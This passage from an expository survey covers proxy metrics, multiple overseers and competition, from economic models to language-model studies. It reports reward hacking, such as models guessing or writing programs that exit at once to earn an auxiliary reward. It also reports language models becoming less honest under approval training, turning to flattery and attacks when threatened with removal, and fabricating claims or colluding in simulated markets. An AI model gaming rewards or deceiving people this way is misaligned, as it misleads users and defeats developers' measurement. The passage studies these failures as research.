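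*Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (Dixit, 1997) uses common agency to explain why public bodies, which often answer to several parties with different aims, tend to have weaker incentives than private firms. In the table, weak incentives are a pure loss only because every valuable task has a measured result. When something important goes unmeasured, weak incentives are often optimal in the multitask model, so having many overseers may protect a public body from some of the distortion that a strong bonus would cause.

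One remedy is to stop overseers from attaching incentives to one another's results. In the lecture notes' model, this restores the bonus they would have chosen together, but according to the notes, such separation is difficult in politics. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes making some of the monitoring contingent. The overseers then coordinate their incentives if the agent's risk aversion falls quickly enough as its wealth rises, and the agent has reason to treat the tasks as complementary instead of trading one off against another.

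Incentives can also become stronger when overseers act separately. In common agency, overseers have to compensate the agent for extra effort. In Wang and Huang's model, total effort is fixed, and an overseer can raise its evaluation weight without compensating the agent. In the example with two measured tasks and one unmeasured task, suppose that each of two overseers cares only about its own measured task and can choose a weight of 1 or 3. If only one overseer raises its weight, effort on its task rises from 0.44 to 0.76. If the other has already raised its weight, doing the same increases effort on its own task from 0.19 to 0.48. Both therefore choose 3, which reduces effort on the unmeasured task from 0.11 to 0.03 and raises the total loss from 3.8 to 9.5 percent.

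### Training one model on several rewards

AI developers often combine several rewards when they train a language model, for example one for correct answers and one for short ones. This is similar to having several overseers, except that a single developer decides how to combine the rewards. Averaging can cancel independent errors when all the metrics measure the same goal, but these rewards measure different things.

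In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study training with two rewards, one of which is easier to earn than the other. In their theoretical model, the system can pursue the main reward, an auxiliary reward, or neither. Pursuing the auxiliary reward always earns it and sometimes earns the main reward by chance. Pursuing the main reward is less reliable because the task is hard. They prove that if the developer treats the two rewards equally, training eventually leads the system to pursue only the auxiliary reward, even if it initially favours the main one.

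A small difference in average reward is enough for training to favor the auxiliary reward over the main one. In one example, a system that pursues the auxiliary reward earns 1.10 points on average, and a system that pursues the main reward earns 1.01. If the true goal gives the main reward a weight of 0.9 and the auxiliary reward a weight of 0.1, the first system scores 0.19 on the goal and the second scores 0.83. During training, the score on the goal rises at first, because the system learns to pursue at least one of the rewards, and then falls as the system comes to favor the auxiliary reward.

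Here, the system abandons a task that the developer measures accurately and rewards as much as the other. The choice is all or nothing, so the option with a slightly higher average reward eventually displaces the other completely. In the multitask model's square-root example, by contrast, diminishing returns ensure that every task with a positive weight gets some effort, and only the unmeasured tasks are neglected.

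Li and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics problems. One auxiliary reward was for answers shorter than 200 tokens (the units of text a model processes). Another was for negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5 percent of the problems. This second reward stood in for a flaw in a grading program. The table gives the share of new problems that models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters solved in at least one of four attempts.

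| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Correctness plus brevity | 13.8% | 22.0% |
| Correctness plus negative answers | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 45.3% | 58.1% |
| Negative answer counts only if correct | 49.4% | 63.2% |

When the two rewards were added, the models trained for brevity gave bare guesses of about nine tokens, and those trained with the other reward gave negative answers almost every time. Short correct solutions exist, so the brevity models resorted to guessing even though their two rewards were compatible. Their guesses were also both correct and short more often than the answers of models trained for correctness alone, because those models seldom met the length limit. Whether the brevity result counts as a failure therefore depends on how much the developer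 values long correct answers.

The same thing happened in programming. When the smaller model was rewarded for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, its success rate was 9.6 percent, compared with 32.5 percent when it was trained only to pass the tests. When it was rewarded for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, it learned to write programs that exited at once, and its success rate fell to zero.

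Giving the auxiliary reward less weight did not reliably help. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, the larger model stayed at 61.6 percent, but the smaller one fell to 4.0 percent. With the same weights for correctness and brevity, both models collapsed. The training method partly explains this. It samples a group of answers to each problem, divides the differences in score by their spread within the group, and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If no answer to a hard problem is correct, the scores differ only in the auxiliary reward, and dividing by the spread makes a difference of 0.1 count as much as a difference of 1. An auxiliary reward with a small weight can therefore strongly affect training on problems where the main reward gives no guidance.

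Several other methods also failed, including one that rescales each reward separately and one that turns the combination into a constraint. A variant of the training method that doesn't divide by the spread failed too, so that division can't be the only cause. Requiring both rewards at once avoided the collapse in only one of the four mathematics settings.

Li and colleagues propose a method that gives credit for the auxiliary reward only when the answer also earns the main one. It kept most of the gain in correctness and shortened the mathematical answers by 33 to 44 percent compared with training on correctness alone. In common agency, overseers do harm by penalizing success on one another's tasks. Here, all other credit depends on success at the main task, so the agent gains nothing by neglecting it.

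To choose the main reward, they briefly train a separate copy of the model on each reward and select the reward that changes its copy least, because they expect an easily exploited reward to push a model into unusual behaviour quickly. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested, although they note that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects the true goal.

The auxiliary rewards were artificial and easy to exploit, so the experiments show that collapse can happen, not how common it is in commercial training. Most of the tests used two rewards. In a test with three (correctness, brevity and negative answers), adding the rewards together led the models to exploit both auxiliary rewards and sharply reduced correctness. The conditional rule produced much higher correctness and still shortened the answers. However, the rule requires one reward to take priority,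 so it does not resolve cases where several overseers have equal claims on the same agent.

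## Competition for rank on one metric

An overseer with a single metric can also set many agents against one another by rewarding them for their rank. Suppose a ministry pays every school a bonus for each point it scores. One school's exam drilling then doesn't affect its neighbours' bonuses. If the ministry instead pays only the highest-scoring school, ten extra points for one school hurt its rival exactly as much as losing ten points would, because only the difference between their scores matters. The rival can restore the original ranking by drilling too, but both schools have then given up lessons from which pupils would have learned more.

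### A contest between content creators

Online platforms often recommend the content that they expect to attract the most clicks, shares or watch time. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model how this affects what people create. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality, q, and the amount of gaming tricks in it, x, such as a sensational headline. Both raise engagement, the platform's metric, but users like quality and dislike tricks. In a simple version of their main example,

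M = q + x (engagement)

G = 1 + q − x (the user's benefit)

cost to the creator = q + γx

The 1 is what a user gets from an item made with no effort. A unit of tricks takes γ units of effort, where γ is less than 1, so tricks are always the easier way to raise engagement.

All creators choose q and x at the same time. A user then arrives, and the platform recommends the item with the highest engagement, skipping any item the user would refuse because its benefit to them is negative. The creator of the recommended item earns 1. The others earn nothing but still incur their costs.

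Because users can refuse, creators have to invest in quality. A creator uses tricks alone up to x = 1, where the user's benefit reaches zero. Beyond that, each added unit of tricks needs a unit of quality to keep the user. The most engaging items therefore have both the most tricks and the highest quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, items with more tricks never have lower quality, as long as tricks cost something and all users tolerate them equally.

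They looked for the same pattern in 1,730 people's ratings of tweets, using how angry a tweet's author seemed as the measure of tricks and the tweet's number of favorites as the measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological feeds. Favorites are themselves a form of engagement, so the result could just mean that angry tweets attract more of them.

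No fixed choice of q and x can be an equilibrium, because a rival who knew it could win by offering slightly more engagement. Creators therefore randomize. At equilibrium, each of P creators spends 1/P on average, so together they spend the full value of the prize. The table applies these equations to the average recommended item when there are two creators.

| How the platform ranks | Cost of tricks (γ) | Quality | Tricks | User's benefit |
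|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| By engagement | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| At random | any above 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| By quality | any above 0 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.67 |

### Why costlier tricks can lower quality

Raising the cost of tricks from 0 to 0.5 cuts average quality from 0.67 to 0.14. Creators won't spend more than the prize is worth, so spending on tricks leaves less for quality. When tricks are free, all spending goes into quality. When they cost 0.5, a creator's first 0.5 of spending buys only tricks, and each unit of quality after that costs 1.5 because it comes with another unit of tricks.

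Immorlica and colleagues prove that in their linear example, with two or more creators, quality falls steadily as tricks take more effort. The proof assumes that all users have the same tolerance for tricks and that effortless content is not too unpleasant for them. They suggest that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would then need less effort to work out how to game them.

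This advice depends on whether G is quality or the user's benefit. In the table, raising the cost of tricks from 0 to 0.9 lowers quality but reduces tricks by more, so the user's benefit rises from 0 to 0.27. If G is the user's benefit, raising that cost therefore helps. Ranking by quality would give users a benefit of 1.67, so the distortion falls from 1.67 to 1.40.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that in their linear example, if users are identical and get some benefit from effortless content, they are always better off with random recommendations than with ranking by engagement. This holds even when tricks take a lot of effort, and even though random recommendations give creators no reason to make any effort. In a related example about watch time, with two types of user, ranking by engagement can be better or worse than choosing at random. It was better in a case where the two types were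 fairly similar.

When users differ in their tolerance for tricks, ranking by engagement can produce less actual engagement than ranking by quality. If users fall into N types with very different tolerances, a creator can realistically aim at only one type, or about 1/N of the audience, and so has reason to invest less. In one case where tricks are free, average quality is at most 1/N under engagement ranking, compared with 2/3 when the platform ranks by quality. Ranking by quality also produces more engagement in a case constructed for large N, which cannot happen when users are identical.

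Whether a creator has any rival matters much more than the number of rivals. A lone creator would be recommended anyway and has no reason to use tricks, so the user's benefit is 1. If tricks are free, adding a second creator lowers the benefit to 0, and it stays there with a hundred creators, although each then spends only a hundredth of the prize on average. If tricks cost 0.5, the benefit is higher with ten creators (0.22) than with two (0.08). In the commons game, the group's loss grew with every additional user, but here the value of the prize limits the creators' total spending.

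### Sabotage

Contestants can also improve their rank by pulling others down. The economist Edward Lazear analysed this problem in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), which models workers who compete for a higher-paid position. In a simplified version with two workers, each chooses an amount of effort, e, and an amount of sabotage, s. The first worker's output is

M₁ = e₁ − s₂ + noise

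and the worker with the higher output earns W more than the other. Let h be the increase in the chance of winning from one more unit of output. If effort costs e²/2 and sabotage costs ks²/2, each worker does best with

e = Wh and s = Wh/k.

When pay depends on rank, a colleague's loss of output improves a worker's rank as much as an equal gain of their own. A larger pay gap between ranks therefore encourages sabotage as well as effort, even when the firm measures output correctly.

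If k is 2, sabotage destroys half of what effort produces. The best pay gap is then a third of what it would be if sabotage were impossible, and the surplus it yields (output minus the workers' costs) is a sixth as large. If the firm kept the larger gap, the surplus would be negative, and the firm would do better to hold no contest. Lazear concluded that a firm may gain by paying winners and losers more equally.

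The motive for sabotage weakens as the number of contestants grows. When n equal workers compete for one position, lowering a colleague's output by one unit gains the saboteur only 1/(n − 1) as much as producing one more unit, because the other colleagues also benefit. Gaming one's own score does not help the other colleagues in this way.

### Training language models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models become less honest when they learn to win over an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

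A language model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 items per task. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose the message they preferred. The researchers trained the first model to produce the message the majority chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the 20 people thought of the messages.

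After training, the models wrote messages for 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked each message for particular faults. The table gives the results for text feedback. El and Zou call the unsupported numbers disinformation, although the check identified only figures missing from the source material.

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% | 2.60% (+14%) |
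| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Unsupported numbers in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Unsupported numbers in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% | 5.53% (−29%) |

The largest percentage rise, 189 percent, is from a low base of 17 faulty posts out of 1,024 to about 49. Qwen's 40 percent rise in misrepresentation means about four more sales pitches that contain it. In return, the audience chose Qwen's posts over those of its untrained version 57.5 percent of the time.

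Llama's posts also became more popular, with a win rate of 52.4 percent, but contained fewer unsupported numbers, so a model could gain popularity with this audience without inventing more numbers. Both models' rates of unsupported numbers ended at around 5 percent, which was higher than Qwen's original rate and lower than Llama's. Training may have pulled them towards a rate that the audience tended to reward.

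Two of the comparisons in the paper's abstract combine results from different training runs. One pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales gain came from Llama trained without text feedback, where deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 percent. The 14.0 percent rise came from Llama trained with text feedback. The other comparison, for elections, pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism.

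El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by averages of 19 and 18 percent. Unsupported numbers in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6 percent. Each rate is an average over three runs of the automatic check, so the reported spread doesn't show how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

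### Rivalry or ordinary training on approval

The experiment shows that training on an audience's approval can increase some faults, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition. During training, the same model writes both messages, and the audience picks the one it prefers. This is best-of-two selection, or one bit of optimization pressure per item, on a proxy that rewards appeal instead of accuracy. No opponent adapts to what the model has learned. Different versions compete only after training, when the trained model is matched against the untrained model or the version trained by the other method.

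To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers would need to compare copies trained against one another with a copy trained on the same audience's ratings of single messages. *Moloch's Bargain* does not make this comparison. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) compares competitive with non-competitive training, but for legal reasoning instead of honesty. It found no reliable benefit from competition in four tests, but the tests were too small to rule out a modest effect.

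Competition can help when the metric is accurate. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), models trained by competing with one another on mathematics problems. They scored between 0.861 and 0.878, depending on how the researchers chose opponents, slightly above the 0.857 scored by a model trained alone. The correctness of a mathematical answer is much harder to game than the persuasiveness of a sales pitch.

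### More than two competitors

Other experiments had existing models compete without training them to win. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), Ma, Ma and colleagues told models in a group debate that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. An AI grader scored their answers for flattery, boasting, inflammatory language and personal attacks. Higher scores in the table mean more of this behaviour.

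| Task | Ordinary debate, 4 models | Contest, 4 models | Contest, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.92 |

The first two columns are for the same four models, so the instructions about the contest must explain most of the difference. The behaviour was milder with ten models than with four on all three tasks. Other measures were mixed. Debates among ten models drifted off topic more often on the factual questions (58 percent, against 30 percent with four) and on the research questions, but less often on the essays. The six added models may have been better behaved than the original four, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

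The instructions also combined rivalry with a threat of removal, and the threat alone can change behaviour. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), single agents chose memes to post in a simulated market and earned points for upvotes. When an agent's survival depended on reaching a financial target, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 percent. In separate tournaments between agents, the ethical ones finished higher overall.

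*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compares sources of pressure more directly. In a market with seller reputations, sellers deceived buyers about equally often whether the pressure came from a price war, higher platform fees or debt. When a system of warrants was added, average deception was close to zero under fees and debt but stayed about the same in the price war. Results varied so much between runs that this is only weak evidence that rivalry has a special effect.

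In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three language models to recommend one of ten skincare products with identical specifications. One brand was well known and the other nine were invented. Chu and Hou varied how many of the nine invented brands gamed the recommendation by adding false claims of clinical evidence to their descriptions.

| Brands making false claims | Known brand recommended | Chance of recommendation for each brand making claims |
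|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

When only one unknown brand made a false claim, the claim was very effective because nothing else distinguished the product. Once every unknown brand made one, the claims no longer set any of them apart, and the models mostly went back to recommending the familiar brand. Unknown brands still could not safely abstain, because in 1,414 trials where others made claims, the models never recommended an unknown brand that made none.

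Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is individually best and all end up worse off. The comparison doesn't quite fit if only recommendations count, because each unknown brand gets 0.7 percent of them when all nine make claims and none when no brand does. The brands lose as a group only if making the claims costs them more than this small gain is worth. For buyers, the number of false claims rises from one to nine, while the claims' influence on the recommendation nearly disappears.

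Richer simulations make it harder to separate the causes. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied language models that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, usually four at a time. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent one another, 12.6 percent contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude. The odds of a model sending such an email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent it one. This is a form of coupling through conduct instead of rank, although the data can't establish that one email caused the other.

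Nobody had trained these models to win or told them to deceive. About two thirds of the faulty emails made false factual claims. Where the models' reasoning for these claims was available, the main AI grader found explicit intent to deceive in none of 131 cases, and two other graders found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. Some of these claims may have been mistakes about past payments or deliveries. The study didn't vary the number of competitors, and it compared competing agents with lone ones only on business results. Average profit was $1,447 with rivals and $3,076 without. Lower profit is unsurprising when several sellers share the same customers, and the gap doesn't show how much dishonesty the rivalry caused.

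Similarity among competitors may matter more than their number. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which language models played 30 merchants writing their own product listings. Merchants rarely invented features when their products differed from their rivals', but did so far more often when many sold nearly the same thing. Similar products have similar true features, so inventing one is an easy way to stand out. Under competitive pressure, merchants instructed to be honest still had fabrication rates between 63 and 80 percent.

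Yang and colleagues then penalized gaming by lowering a merchant's reputation, and therefore its sales, when customers complained too often. The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. Fabrication fell sharply only when a merchant whose reputation had dropped was also reminded to reconsider its recent behaviour. When merchants retained this lesson, the fabrication rate settled at about 20 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and 16 percent for Gemma-3-27B, the two models that had fabricated most. The clickbait model assumes that creators respond automatically to the cost of tricks, but these merchants needed help connecting lost sales with their own behaviour.

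## Selection of practices over generations

Practices in a market can change even if no merchant reflects on them. Merchants who sell little go out of business and newcomers copy those who sell a lot, so whatever raises sales spreads, including false claims that the merchants sincerely believe. Simulations of this selection can show how long the change takes, where it stops and what might prevent it, all of which John and colleagues' general argument left open.

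### Laboratories that never cheat

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 research laboratories. M is the payoff a lab earns, mainly from publishing papers, and G is reliable knowledge. Each lab inherits its methods from an earlier lab, as when a former student sets up a new group, and keeps them until it closes. No lab cheats or adjusts its methods to raise its payoff.

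Effort, e, stands for rigour and runs from 1 to 100. Power, W, is the chance that a true hypothesis gives a positive result, and it covers the whole research process, not just the statistical test. Two formulas link them to a lab's output:

chance of starting a study in a time step = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

chance that a false hypothesis gives a positive result = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Rigour therefore slows a lab down but prevents false positives. In the model, one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. The table applies these rules over 100 time steps to labs with a power of 0.8.

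| Effort | Studies | False-positive rate | Papers | Papers with true findings | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the most careful one in the table. It also publishes more true findings, because it works faster and the model holds power constant. Its methods are therefore worse for G only if false papers do enough harm. If each false paper cancels out a true one, G falls from 2.2 to −52. If readers could spot and ignore false papers without effort, the least careful lab would be more useful.

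### How small steps add up

In each time step, one lab closes and another opens. The simulation picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one that has earned the most, which amounts to about 3.3 bits of selection. The new lab's effort differs from its parent's in only 1 percent of cases, and then rarely by more than two units. All labs start with an effort of 75, so no single round of selection, however strict, could bring them close to 1.

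For each setting, Smaldino and McElreath averaged 50 runs of a million steps, long enough to replace every lab about 10,000 times. When power stayed at 0.8 and effort could change, effort collapsed and the false-positive rate rose to about 0.67. When effort stayed fixed and power could change, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so every hypothesis tested positive. Smaldino and McElreath consider the second outcome unrealistic, because no lab could get away with confirming everything and outsiders can measure at least some aspects of power.

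A single strong optimizer maximizing the number of papers would choose the same methods. The population adopts them because each new lab starts from the methods of a previous winner, as in the knockout tournament. Unlike in the tournament, imperfect copying also keeps producing new methods to select from.

The decline is hard to avoid under these rules. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) adapted the simulation to test random audits. Without audits, 99.8 percent of runs ended at the highest possible false-positive rate.

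### Why replication does not stop the decline

Other labs can expose a false finding by repeating the study. Smaldino and McElreath set an extreme penalty for being exposed this way. A lab gains 1 point for a new positive result and another 0.1 if a different lab replicates it, but loses 100 if the replication fails. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when a quarter or half of all studies were replications.

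To find out why, they compared careful labs (effort 75) with careless ones (effort 15) in a simpler simulation without copying. With enough replication, the careful labs could gain more on average, because one failed replication subtracts more from a lab's total than either kind of lab is likely to gain in 100 steps. In the simulation with copying, however, the parent is the lab with the highest total out of ten. The highest totals belong to careless labs that, by luck, never get caught. Raising the penalty would not change this, because it affects only labs that get caught.

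In another set of runs, labs could also inherit and change their rate of replication. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, found that a coding error had stopped these rates from having any effect. They discovered the error by rewriting the simulation from its published description, and doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught it.

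In the corrected version, replications rise from 1 percent of studies to nearly 100 percent after about 730,000 steps, then decline. They spread at first because journals in the model publish every replication, which earns half a point, while a new study at an effort of 75 has only a 12.5 percent chance of earning a full point. A replication earns the half point whatever its result, so labs gain by doing replications quickly and carelessly. As effort falls, the chance that a new study gives a positive result rises towards 68 percent, and new studies come to earn more points on average than replications. The false-positive rate still ends at 0.67, so the original conclusion stands. The other main results closely match the original.

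### When rigour helps a lab publish

Rigour brings a lab in this model no advantage in publishing new results. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, change that by assuming that effort also helps a lab choose better hypotheses, for instance by working out a theory first. The chance that a hypothesis is true becomes

(b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

which rises from b₀ at the lowest effort towards b₁ at very high effort.

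They simulated 100 labs in three settings, with 1,000 runs each. Effort fell to its minimum when the share of true hypotheses was fixed, whether at 1 percent or at 25 percent. When effort could raise the share from 1 towards 25 percent, effort increased and false positives became rare. Effort increased in this setting because only there did labs that cut corners test more false hypotheses and get fewer publishable results.

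This good outcome is less secure than it looks. Suppose labs detect every true hypothesis, the false-positive rate is still 4 percent at maximum effort, and effort takes as much time as in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Stewart and Plotkin's formulas then give the following output over 100 time steps.

| Effort | Papers | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99% |
| 1.7 | 18 | 43% |
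| 7 | 21 | 14% |
| 30 | 19 | 11% |

A lab with an effort of 7 publishes less if it becomes slightly more or slightly less careful. If it gave up all rigour and dropped to an effort of 1, it would publish almost five times as much. The population stays near 7 only because labs change their methods in small steps, and the first steps towards carelessness reduce output. A strong optimizer that compared all possible methods would choose an effort of 1. So here many weak optimizers do far less damage than a strong one would, provided they start on the high-effort side of the dip in output and none of them makes a large jump.

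Stewart and Plotkin accept that minimum effort is always a stable outcome too. For the hypotheses they simulate, good practice can last without replication only if careful methods can cut the false-positive rate to about 8 percent. Less accurate methods are enough if effort can raise the share of true hypotheses to as much as half. The requirement relaxes further if 1 percent of studies are replications, although replication alone does not sustain good practice. Too much replication can undermine it, because labs that mostly replicate gain little from choosing better hypotheses. Labs end up not replicating at all if they can choose how much to replicate and failed replications carry heavy penalties.

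### Agents who care about the goal

The researchers in these models have no motive to do good work. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) combines selection with agents who may care about the goal. The model draws on the multitask theory of incentives and applies to any competition judged using a proxy.

Each agent has a level of effort, e, and a practice, which determines how that effort is divided between proxy and goal. Braganza draws the proxy and the goal as two directions separated by an angle γ, the goal angle. The practice is a direction at an angle θ from the proxy, so that

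proxy value M = e · cos θ

goal value G = e · cos(γ − θ)

In the main runs, γ is 45°. An agent whose practice points straight at the proxy (θ = 0°) gets 1 unit of M and 0.71 units of G from each unit of effort. An agent whose practice points straight at the goal (θ = 45°) gets 0.71 units of M and 1 unit of G. If γ were 90°, a practice pointing straight at the proxy would add nothing to G, and at larger angles it would reduce G.

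Agents choose their effort but inherit their practice. In every time step, each agent compares its proxy value with a survival threshold. The level of competition, c, is the share of agents below the threshold, so at c = 0.9 only the top tenth are safe. An agent's utility has three parts:

- the distance between its proxy value and the threshold, raised to the power 0.88, which counts as a loss 2.25 times as large if the agent is below the threshold
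- its goal value multiplied by g, the strength of its intrinsic motive
- the cost of effort, e² divided by the agent's talent.

The agent tries several changes in effort and adopts the one that gives it the highest utility. Selection follows, and in the main runs an agent below the threshold has roughly a 10 percent chance of being removed in each step. A newcomer with random talent replaces it and copies the practice of a random agent above the threshold, with a random error (standard deviation 2°).

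Braganza typically used 100 agents and ran the simulation ten times at each level of competition. Practices started out spread evenly between proxy and goal, with an average angle of 22.5°.

### How much competition is best

When agents had no intrinsic motive (g = 0), goal value after 100 steps was highest at a competition level of about c = 0.6. Agents had little reason to work when competition was low, and when it was high, many reduced their effort because they saw no chance of reaching the threshold. At c = 0.9, average utility was negative.

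Most of this pattern comes from discouragement rather than selection, since the best level was still about 0.7 when Braganza switched selection off. Selection did move the average angle of practices towards the proxy, and it did so faster when competition was stronger. Competition also tended to remove less talented agents, which is good for the goal, but newcomers do not inherit talent, so this benefit cannot build up over generations as the change in practices does.

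The proxy can be a poor guide to how much competition to allow. When γ was 90°, proxy value still peaked at a competition level of about 0.6, while goal value peaked at a much lower level. A ministry that judged its policy by test scores alone would make schools compete too hard.

### How intrinsic motivation halts the drift

Braganza then gave all agents a moderate intrinsic motive (g = 1) and ran the simulation for 10,000 steps. Practices still moved towards the proxy but stopped before reaching it. The best level of competition fell to about 0.2. Agents with very proxy-oriented practices need less effort to produce a given proxy value, but they contribute less to something they care about, so they work less hard and are more likely to fall below the threshold.

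A simplified version shows where the drift should stop. Suppose that each unit of M is worth a fixed amount k to the agent and each unit of G is worth g. An agent with talent t then chooses the effort

e = (t/2) · [k cos θ + g cos(γ − θ)]

and produces a proxy value of e · cos θ. Selection favours the practice that makes this value highest. If g is zero, that practice is θ = 0°, pure proxy orientation. If g equals k, it is a quarter of γ, or about 11°. Each unit of effort then yields 0.83 units of G, compared with 0.71 under pure proxy orientation.

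If these agents could choose their practice as well as their effort, they would choose an angle of half γ, or 22.5°. In this simplified version, selection always settles at half the angle the agents would choose. The full simulation behaves similarly. When Braganza let agents choose their practices, the drift stopped at roughly twice the angle it had before.

Braganza argues that a partial drift fits the evidence better than a complete collapse. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of published studies in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. The studies' average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24 percent, but it showed no trend over time. This is compatible with either a drift that stopped partway or standards that were always low. Braganza's model gives every agent the same intrinsic motive, so it can't show whether such a motive would survive if it varied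 between agents and newcomers inherited it.

### Whether the number of agents matters

Braganza varied the number of agents from 10 to 500, which changed how much the results differed between runs but not where practices settled. Stronger competition and faster removal of losing agents made practices settle sooner, but at the same point. Only the goal angle and the strength of the intrinsic motive substantially changed where practices settled. These results held when Braganza changed the utility function and the selection rule.

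In this model, weak selection eventually distorts practices as much as strong selection does. But the goal value agents produce also depends on their effort, which varies with competition.

The number of agents has so little effect partly because the threshold is a fixed share of the population, which gives an agent in a group of 500 the same odds as one in a group of 10. If the number of safe places were fixed at ten, going from 20 agents to 100 would raise c from 0.5 to 0.9. Practices would drift faster, and more agents would give up. Braganza's agents also have no shared resource to damage, so the model leaves out the harm that extra users do in the commons game.

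### Changing who gets funded and what gets published

If selection causes the problem, changing its rules might solve it. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) tested reforms that funders and journals could introduce while universities continued to hire by publication count. In this version of the model, labs differ only in their false-positive rate, rigour takes no extra time, and each study costs one unit of funding. At each step, ten randomly chosen labs apply for one grant. New labs still copy the most published lab in a group of ten.

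Giving the grant to a random applicant slowed the decline but led to the same result as giving it to the applicant with the most papers. A lottery favours neither careful nor careless labs, so selection through hiring still decides the outcome. Giving the grant to the most rigorous applicant kept false findings rare, especially when grants were small. With large grants, a lab that was lucky early could publish for a long time without having to show its rigour again.

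Publishing negative results helped under the lottery only if journals accepted them almost as readily as positive ones. If journals publish 90 percent of negative results, then with the model's other settings, a lab with a 5 percent false-positive rate publishes 91 papers from 100 studies, while a lab that gets a positive result for every false hypothesis publishes nearly 100. Selection can act on even this small difference over many generations.

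Better peer review has a similar limit. If reviewers block 90 percent of false positives and journals publish no negative results, the careful lab publishes about 8 papers from 100 studies and the careless one 17, so careless labs still spread. Review does cut the false share of the careless lab's papers from 92 to 53 percent. Smaldino and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where good but imperfect review improved the literature but not the labs.

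The most practical reform Smaldino and colleagues tested was a lottery restricted to labs that met a minimum standard. Excluding only labs with false-positive rates above about 30 percent often cut the share of false findings in the literature by 60 percent compared with a pure lottery. They also conclude that it would help to give about a fifth of grants to the most rigorous labs and the rest at random. Both reforms assume that funders can observe a lab's false-positive rate, but funders would have to estimate it, and Smaldino and colleagues warn that labs could learn to game an automated assessment.

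Institutions can also change limits on output. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an academic system in which language models play the researchers. Doubling the number of papers that university researchers could submit from each project raised the number of accepted papers by 63 to 69 percent. Much of this increase follows from the simulation's design, because each conference accepts a fixed share of submissions. With a fixed number of grants, however, the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 39 to 24 percent, a loss that a count of papers would not show.

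### When the reviewers adapt too

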